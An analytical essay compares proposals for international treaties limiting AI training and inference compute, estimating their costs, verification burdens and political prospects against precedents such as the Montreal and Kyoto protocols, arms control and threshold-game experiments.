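*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Its chapter "How to not build AGI" proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output, including the model's training, at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a stricter text with no speed cap. It would ban developing, possessing or using any system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, so the ban would shut down nearly every leading model. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes that the United States and Britain start with national caps.

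A later plan by Miotti and others, *A Narrow Path* (2025), raises the training limit to 10²⁷ FLOP and adds a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on processing speed. These figures come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals. Of these, only *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay set a hard limit on speed, and the comparison lists no total cap on inference for any of them.

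*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict training but let people keep using existing models. Two of its clauses could still restrict inference. One would let the treaty's technical body limit how fast chips run, to make inference easier to tell apart from training. The other would let the United States and China, which would jointly govern the agreement, limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. Over time, a production limit would work much like a total cap.

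Scher and colleagues accept that their approach depends on timing, because a treaty would also have to control inference if a company had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. By July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was complaining that AI companies were automating their own jobs before everyone else's.

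*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out "Plan A", a scenario the group recommends but does not predict. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the United States and China first pause new training, probably by verifying that chips do only inference. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that data centres serving customers would operate much as they do now, while those used for training would publish what they do. In the 2030s, governments add a total cap with tradable permits, loose enough for the economy to double every year. In a forum discussion of the plan, one contributor preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power, which would limit inference much more tightly.

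| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on running AI | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | No speed or total cap, but a ban on using systems above the training limit | Nearly all the leading ones would stop |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Could continue below both limits, the larger ones under licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for each system | Could continue below both limits |
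| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed cap, but monitoring of chip clusters above a small size | Could continue in monitored data centres |
| Plan A | A pause, then a rising ceiling on capability | None at first, later a loose total cap | Could continue |

### What 10²⁰ FLOP/s means in chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s therefore equals about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, and the limit in *A Narrow Path* equals about 10,000.

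The number is smaller with newer chips, but how much smaller depends on how operations are counted. A footnote in Keep the Future Human equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's later B200s. A B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the tenfold difference probably comes from counting less precise operations, which chips perform faster. A treaty would have to specify which operations count. For training, Scher and colleagues use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the number of operations actually performed.

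Who the speed cap restricts depends on what counts as one system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* counts a computation towards an output only if changing the computation could change that output. Two customers' conversations do not affect each other, so they count separately. A model with 100 billion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, one five-millionth of Aguirre's cap. A million copies working together on one project would use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a fifth of Aguirre's cap but twice the limit in *A Narrow Path*.

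On this reading, a speed cap would hardly affect ordinary customers. It would mainly restrain very large teams of AI agents, such as those a company might use to automate its own research. But the same appendixes suggest estimating a model's speed from the speed of the whole cluster running it. By that measure, a company serving a popular model from more than 100,000 chips would exceed the cap. It could probably comply by splitting the cluster into parts that don't communicate, with little noticeable effect on its customers.

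The training limit could affect customers sooner. No model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, but the compute used in training has grown several-fold a year, so some of the newest models may have passed it. Under the rules proposed in Keep the Future Human, nobody could use such a model at any speed.

A total cap would affect far more people than a speed cap. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. If each were as fast as an H100, 200 systems at Aguirre's speed limit would use all of them, so the speed cap leaves plenty of room for AI use to grow. A total cap at half the present stock would make computing power scarce and raise its price. Users who could pay least, such as students and people on free plans, would drop out first, while banks, armies and AI laboratories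 would keep buying. A total cap that relied on prices would therefore remove many harmless uses before it affected the dangerous ones.

### How much money is involved

Benjamin Todd, a writer who reviewed AI forecasts in October 2026, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips.

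Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power. Deloitte forecast in late 2025 that inference would take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. The leading developers probably use a larger share for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research and training. Kokotajlo has suggested a rule that companies use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and no more than 20 per cent for research. Inspectors could check such a split now or in the near future, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

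If a treaty limited inference but not training, companies could use the idle chips to train stronger models. An inference cap would therefore need a training cap alongside it.

Ownership of the chips is concentrated, and most of the large owners are American. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million, under 6 per cent, to China. Production is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC's sales in 2025 were about $120 billion, and a little under a fifth of that came from AI chips. Those AI chip sales equal between 2 and 3 per cent of Taiwan's national income, so a tight total cap could hurt Taiwan more than the United States relative to the size of its economy.

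The table compares the American amounts with the earlier treaty costs, each as a share of one year's US national income.

| Item | Amount | Share of US national income |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, forecast total cost | $21 billion | 0.5% of 1985 income |
| Kyoto Protocol, forecast total cost | $325 billion | 5.5% of 1990 income |
| Chemical weapons declarations and inspections, each year | About $8 million | Less than 0.0001% of 1999 income |
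| Destroying the US chemical stockpile, total | About $40 billion | 0.15% of 2023 income |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, yearly rate in July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.3% of 2026 income |
| Investment planned by four companies for 2026 | About $650 billion | 2% of 2026 income |

There is no comparable figure for fishing quotas. They cost the United States little but matter a great deal to places like the Faroe Islands, where fish make up about 90% of goods exports.

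The two AI rows show the yearly size of the business, not the cost of a treaty, while the Montreal and Kyoto rows estimate what the limits would have cost over several decades. Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from abroad. A cap would eliminate only part of the business, and investors would put some of the money to other uses. On the other hand, revenue can understate what customers lose. If a firm pays $100 for AI to do work that would otherwise cost $1,000, a ban costs the firm $900 and the AI company at most $100.

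Growth makes the estimate even less certain. A total cap at today's use would cost almost nothing on the first day, but OpenAI's revenue is growing roughly threefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled each year for two years, it would reach $900 billion, nearly 3 per cent of US national income. Kokotajlo puts the value of automating the whole economy at about $40 trillion a year, which is more than all of US national income. The range of estimates for AI is wider than the range of forecasts for Kyoto's cost, which also varied widely.

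Much of this growth doesn't depend on better models. Semafor's technology columnist argued in July 2026 that existing AI could drive years of innovation even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies built more data centres. Kokotajlo likewise expects existing models to transform the economy about as much as the internet did. A training limit would preserve most of that benefit, but a tight total cap would eliminate much of it.

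### What could replace the lost inference

A more efficient AI model may do as much harm as the one it replaces, unlike the chemicals that replaced CFCs. A good substitute for inference therefore has to reduce the risk as well as the computation.

More efficient serving is the closest substitute for the lost use. Engineers can store and reuse earlier calculations, use less precise arithmetic, or activate only part of a model for each token. Users get nearly the same answers with less computation, including users planning a cyberattack. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level. If inference improved at the same rate, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much work after two years and 243 times as much after five. The parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the amount of work constant.

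Their draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and better training methods to slow this down. That would help keep a cap effective, but it would also deny ordinary users cheaper AI.

Smaller models can handle much routine work, such as summarising a letter or answering a simple customer query. A model with a tenth of the active parameters needs about a tenth of the computation per token. It usually does worse on hard problems, which may make it safer. But under a cap on total computation, a company could run ten times as many copies and recover some of the lost ability by having them check each other's work. Small models also improve quickly, partly because developers train them on the output of larger ones. For such models, the accounting rule in Keep the Future Human adds the larger model's training computation to the smaller model's total.

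Narrow models offer a better chance of reducing risk. A system that predicts protein shapes cannot run a company or write malware. Aguirre calls for "Tool AI" of this kind and proposes lighter legal liability for systems that are weak, narrow or unable to act without close human control. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field, and Keep the Future Human recommends extra scrutiny for an expert virology system even if it can do nothing else. Narrow models also cannot easily replace a general assistant, because users value being able to ask it almost anything.

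Ordinary software can replace inference where a task follows fixed rules. A firm that uses 1,000 tokens to sort each of a million invoices needs a billion tokens. If a model could write a sorting program with 100,000 tokens, the firm would need one ten-thousandth as much inference. The program does only what its code specifies, and people can test it before they use it. Better software like this would make a cap easier to tolerate without making general AI more powerful. It would not help much with work that requires judgement, such as diagnosing an unusual illness or arguing a legal case.

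People can do most of the remaining work, but much more slowly and at a far higher price. Suppose someone who earns $50 an hour writes 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens, in an hour. At $15 per million tokens, the same amount of text from a model costs 2 cents. Even if the model uses ten times as many tokens because it reasons first, the person costs about 250 times as much. Somebody may need to check the model's work, which would add to its cost, but the difference would still be very large.

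Human labour would not undo the cap, because people don't become three times as efficient each year. But it becomes harder to bring back the longer firms rely on AI. In Plan A, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. If a government imposed a total cap then, many workers would already have lost their skills and firms would have reorganised around AI.

Ordinary software and people seem the safest substitutes, but neither can do most of what general AI does at a similar cost. Substitutes that can, such as efficient serving and better small models, carry much of the same risk. A speed cap partly avoids this problem because most customers would have nothing to replace.

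### What verification would cost permitted users

Even a treaty that did not cap inference would place some burden on it. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, most chips that run AI can also train it, so inspectors need a way to check an owner's claim to be doing only inference.

Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion and later equipment to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If the four companies spent all $650 billion of their planned investment on data centres, the later equipment would cost between $0.65 billion and $6.5 billion a year. That is 80 to 800 times what chemical weapons declarations and inspections cost the United States each year, but still small compared with the investment.

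The cost would be much higher if the treaty took effect before the monitoring equipment was ready. Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. At their 2025 price, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. If a chip lasts four years, leaving it off for one wastes about $7,800 of its value, while monitoring at 1 per cent of the chip's price would cost about $310. Scher and colleagues think secure remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop, and retrofitting existing chips could then take one or two more. Until then, inspectors would probably need continuous access to data centres.

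Some checks would also restrict how customers' work runs. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a treaty could permit only slow connections. This would have little effect on small models. But companies often spread their largest models across many chips, which have to exchange data quickly for every token, so slow connections could make those models slower or more expensive to use.

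Checking compliance would also reduce privacy. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a system that records a digital fingerprint of every output and then reruns a small sample of the work. A secure computer checks the sample and reports only whether the work complied with the treaty. Rerunning 1 per cent of the traffic would need about 1 per cent more computing power and have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 forbidden outputs. Hospitals and banks might still object to any outside machine reading their data, and intelligence agencies certainly would. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but other states might consider that unfair.

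Checking what people use AI for is harder than checking whether they are training it. Enforcing a treaty that banned certain uses, such as research towards superintelligence, would require examining the content of much more work. Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult this would be and expect it to become harder as AI improves.

A total cap would also require inspectors to find nearly all the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of them. The rest would be hard to find, because inference does not need one huge data centre. A country could spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites of about one megawatt each. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites of this size are hard to tell apart from hospitals, hotels and offices. Such a network would hold only about 0.5 per cent of the world's chips, too few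 to affect a global total much, but enough to run AI at the full speed Aguirre's cap allows.

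## What the treaty record predicts for limits on inference

Monitoring AI chips, capping the speed of each AI system and capping total inference would require very different commitments from states, so the older treaties predict different results for each. These predictions are untested inferences from a few treaties, and they assume that governments will weigh AI roughly as they weighed CFCs, carbon, weapons and fish.

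### What each factor predicts

Governments resisted earlier treaties most when the cost was large and fell heavily on a few firms. A tight total cap would impose that kind of cost, so the states with the most data centres would probably refuse it or insist on a cap too loose to matter. A speed cap would cost far less overall, but nearly all of the cost would fall on the few companies that run very large teams of AI agents. Britain's defence of its CFC industry suggests that these companies' governments would resist at first, but could come to support the cap if the companies found a way to profit. Monitoring might raise the cost of a new data centre by up to 1 per cent, which is too little to keep many states out.

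Most customers would need no substitute under monitoring or a speed cap because they could carry on as before. A total cap would need good substitutes. The closest one is more efficient AI, but the parties would have to keep lowering the cap as efficiency improved. They would probably quarrel over each cut, as the states that fish mackerel do over each quota.

Payments worked best when the payer gained a lot and the recipient's cost was modest and easy to measure. Under a tight total cap, the richest countries would have to give up the most computing power, so nobody could afford to compensate them. Payments could still bring in poorer states. Paying for their monitoring equipment would resemble the Multilateral Fund's work and should succeed for the same reasons. Paying them to accept a speed cap that none of their systems could reach would secure their ratification without restraining them,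 as Russia's surplus permits did.

Penalties on outsiders look more promising, because one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would direct export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment mainly at states outside their agreement. The threat of these controls should work best for an agreement that only requires monitoring, since members could still buy as many chips as they wanted. Under a tight total cap, members would get fewer chips too, so states would benefit less from joining. The threat would also have less influence on China than on most states, because China makes some of its own chips and already faces American export restrictions.

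Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe another kind of trade penalty. An international body would certify states that meet AI safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Customs officers would need to know only where a product came from, not how much inference went into it.

Chemical companies accepted inspections once the rules protected their trade secrets, and AI companies would probably accept monitoring on similar terms. A speed cap would also require inspectors to check which chips work together on one task. Governments would be more likely to object to a total cap on security grounds, because inspectors would have to find nearly every chip, including those that armies and intelligence agencies use.

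Only a total cap would force states to divide a fixed amount. Judging by the fishing record, their claims would add up to more than the total, some states would build data centres early to support a larger claim, and latecomers would hold out for better shares. The dispute over shares could be worse than in fishing, because fleets that hold back can hope for larger catches later, while a state that held back on AI would get no extra computing power in return.

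The six factors together suggest that states would accept monitoring most readily, then a speed cap, and a total cap last, if at all. Scher and colleagues propose a similar order, starting with transparency measures and building up to a full agreement, as arms control treaties usually have. But monitoring is easy to accept partly because it requires little of states. It has almost no depth as a limit on inference, and neither does a speed cap that no system has reached.

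### The Montreal reading

The most hopeful precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, whose first target was one that industry could largely meet with existing methods. Its ban on trade with countries outside the treaty helped convince firms that the limit would bind their competitors too, which made substitutes worth developing. A speed cap slightly above today's largest systems could be a similar first target for AI. If chip suppliers refused to serve countries outside the agreement, developers would have more reason to invest in narrow models that cannot do dangerous work.

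Chipmakers could also come to support the treaty, as DuPont came to support the Montreal Protocol. If owners had to replace all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips with monitored ones, at about $31,000 each, the sellers would take in more than $600 billion. Retrofitting would bring in less, but sellers of monitored chips would still want as many states as possible to join the treaty.

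This reading has two weaknesses. The chemicals that replaced CFCs did the same job with less harm to ozone, and nobody has a comparable substitute for general AI. The American government also estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs even if no other country followed, and it has no such estimate for limiting inference.

### The Kyoto reading

A total cap would raise prices for AI users at once, and most of the large chip owners who would lose business are American. The benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be uncertain and shared with every other country. Exempting poorer countries would make it easier for them to join, but in the 1990s such an exemption gave American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol one of their best arguments. An exemption for China would be even harder to defend, because China is the main rival in AI. On this reading, an inference treaty would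 achieve little without American consent, and the United States would have more reason to refuse than almost any other country.

The argument depends heavily on how much officials think the treaty would reduce the danger. Suppose a total cap costs the United States 1 per cent of national income each year, and officials count an AI catastrophe as a loss of ten years' income. The cap is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points a year. An official who expects a reduction of 1 point will put the benefits at ten times the cost, while one who expects 0.01 points will put them at a tenth of the cost.

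Kyoto's estimated benefit to the United States was so small that, on those figures, reasonable people could agree the treaty was a bad deal for Americans. Nobody can be as confident that a cap on AI inference would be a bad deal. A serious AI accident could also change officials' estimates of the cap's benefit within weeks, without changing its cost.

### The arms-control reading

AI could give a state military power as well as wealth, and states rarely agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also discover military weaknesses. A workable deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or overthrow.

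A simplified version of their model shows why inspection matters. Suppose a deal saves two rivals a total of 20 compared with an arms race, and all of it goes to the state that might cheat. Secretly building a weapon costs that state 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. Success is worth 50, so the expected gain from cheating is 5 − 1 = 4. The state loses the 20 if its rival catches it before it succeeds. It also loses the 20 if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known.

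If the rival detects a failed attempt only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of losing the deal is 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 per cent. The expected loss is 2.9, so the state does better by cheating. If inspections raise detection to 20 per cent, the chance of losing the deal rises to 28 per cent and the expected loss to 5.6, so the state complies. But the deal will still fail if those inspections leave the state too exposed.

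Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three contests that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down.
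- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. It had no weapons programme left to hide there, but the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and could have used what the inspectors learned.
- In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed on narrower ones. At one factory, a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

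AI data centres resemble the aircraft factories more than the battleships, because satellites can find a very large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or planning a cyberattack. Rivals should therefore find it easier to limit the number and size of large data centres than to limit what those centres do.

The simpler limit, a total cap enforced by limiting chips, would make cheating easy to spot but would cost more, possibly too much. Coe and Vaynman note the same tradeoff in a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The great powers could have agreed to one and easily spotted cheating, but the economic loss might have been too great. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

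Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make inspection safer. A neutral body could report only whether a state complied, better sensors could let states watch each other from outside, and open societies are easier to watch. A secure computer that rechecks a sample of AI work and reports only violations would serve much the same purpose as the missile sensor. Openness would help less between the United States and China because China is much less open.

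Bad relations alone need not prevent a deal. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make agreement possible, according to the New Books Network.

Of the four readings, the arms-control one probably best explains why the United States and China might refuse even cheap monitoring. It is less informative about a total cap, because Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the cost of restricting civilian activity.

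### The threshold reading

States are tempted to free-ride when each one's restraint makes only a small difference. They are much less tempted if everyone knows that going past a certain point will bring disaster, because a state that takes more than its share could then ruin itself. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in that situation. States then only have to coordinate on staying below the limit.

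*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The players announced non-binding pledges before deciding how much to contribute.

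When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made no significant difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others but contributed only about half as much.

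Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. A player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 the chip would have paid back, a net saving of €0.95. The table compares this €0.95 with the expected loss from withholding one chip when the group would otherwise have given just enough to be safe.

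| Where the threshold could lie | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

Theory predicts that cooperation will fail once the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95 = 15.8 chips, and it did. The six other groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results for the narrowest and widest cases exactly match the 2012 results, so both sets probably come from the same groups.

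Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds while there is still time to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six players ten rounds to contribute money. Some groups knew they had to reach $120. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a more precise range halfway through.

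| Information | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | 70% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups in each version, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only a fifth of the groups that received that warning gave the $132 needed to be completely safe.

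A well-understood danger point for AI could therefore give governments a selfish reason to cooperate, as trade penalties did for ozone. If researchers showed that a particular model became uncontrollable above a certain speed, every government would want to stay below it for its own sake. Nobody yet knows where such a point lies. In the one-round games run by Barrett and Dannenberg, cooperation collapsed once the threshold could be about 7 per cent above or below its expected value. The groups studied by Hurlstone and colleagues still did fairly well with a margin of 10 per cent, but not 30 per cent. The two main proposals for a speed cap differ by a factor of ten. The danger point would also move as models became more efficient.

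Real governments face temptations that the students in the experiments did not. The students all accepted that the threshold existed, and none of them gained power over the others by approaching it. A government might doubt the danger, or decide that the military advantage was worth the risk.

### How long could two rivals keep a pause?

Even if rivals agree to hold back, the agreement may become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. The pause stops research that makes AI more capable, but companies can still serve customers. Inference, capability research and safety research are separate uses of the same chips.

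If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued from the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It progresses quickly at first by copying the leader, then more slowly as less remains to copy. The world's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up. Its rival therefore has less time to find out and respond.

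In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time goes back to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The monitoring needed to reach 32 per cent costs more when there is less time to detect cheating. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

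| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the price prevents an agreement from the start. If the stock of chips doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. The five-year pause in Plan A would need much better terms than those in the main example.

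Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that a cheating leader would always need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, and that monitoring costs only money. Coe and Vaynman would expect the loss of military secrecy to matter more than the money. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, both countries could still race because each expects the other to. A 32 per cent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

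The model does suggest one reason to limit the growth of inference as part of a wider agreement, which is that chips serving customers could later be used for secret research. A total cap that slowed the building of data centres would give each side more time to respond. A rule that left the same chips idle would not, because a cheating government could switch them back on.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

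A treaty could also give states a share of AI's benefits in return for joining. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to AI systems and sharing profits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an organisation that would offer its members safe AI if they accepted rules such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

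Of these side payments, access to AI services seems the best. A country that receives the services from data centres abroad loses them if it breaks the treaty, much as Canada and Japan would have lost seal skins by hunting at sea. A country that receives chips can keep using them after it breaks the treaty, and inspectors have another site to watch. Profits are easy to withhold, but governments would have to agree on how to measure them.

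Even a small share of computing power set aside for poorer countries could be worth a great deal. One per cent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 200,000 chips, worth roughly $6 billion at the price of an H100, which is more than the Multilateral Fund has approved since 1991. Under a total cap, however, that computing power would have to come out of someone else's share.

The promises in draft treaties are much vaguer. Miotti's draft would oblige states to work "in good-faith" towards distributing the benefits globally, but it names no amount, payer or recipient. The original Montreal Protocol promised help in similarly general terms, and China stayed out until the parties created a fund. Much of the writing on benefit-sharing also has other aims. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned that current development could exclude billions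 of people.

Scholefield and colleagues expect benefit-sharing to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI, and note that leading states might like it as a way to gain customers. The treaty record supports the first expectation if the offer is specific. But shared access would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have leading AI systems.

### When would the limits end?

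States may accept a costly limit more readily if they know how it could end. Finke examined agreements on weapons, climate and ozone, and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a cap on training. During the term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. States could therefore sign before experts agree on what makes AI safe. But a state that wanted the treaty to end would have a reason to block agreement, and companies could prepare to expand as soon as the treaty expired.

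Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

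Easy withdrawal would probably bring in more states, but it would weaken firms' belief that the limit will last, and the Montreal reading depends on that belief. More efficient AI would also loosen an inference cap, whether or not anyone had met the agreed conditions.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments were mostly discussing oversight rather than limits on inference. In early November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

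On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

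These positions fit the expectation that transparency will come before caps. The two states that matter most had not yet accepted even very shallow commitments, and the cost of compliance does not easily explain why.

### Predictions that could prove wrong

Some future events would help show which of the four readings is best. If a cheap and safe substitute for general AI appeared and the United States and China still refused a limit, military rivalry would seem a better explanation than cost. If they accepted intrusive inspections but rejected a total cap, cost would look more important. If scientists identified a precise danger point and governments still raced towards it, the threshold experiments would have been a poor guide.

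The table gives more specific predictions for the years to 2035. Several apply only if serious negotiations begin.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The United States and China will accept binding declarations or chip monitoring before they accept a total cap on inference. | A total cap that binds both countries comes first. |
| The first speed cap will be higher than nearly every commercial system needs when states sign it. | The cap forces widely used services to slow down. |
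| If treaty members threaten to stop selling chips to outsiders, most countries that import their chips will join before the ban begins. | Many of them stay out for years after it begins. |
| China will not join because of that threat alone. | China joins without receiving any other concession. |
| Once talks on dividing a total cap begin, countries will claim more than the total and speed up the building of data centres. | They agree on shares quickly, with no unusual construction. |
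| Companies that sell monitored chips will support a treaty before the developers of the largest agent systems do. | The developers support it first. |
| Military data centres will be exempt from routine inspection or will be among the last issues that negotiators settle. | The two leading powers agree early to routine inspections of military sites. |
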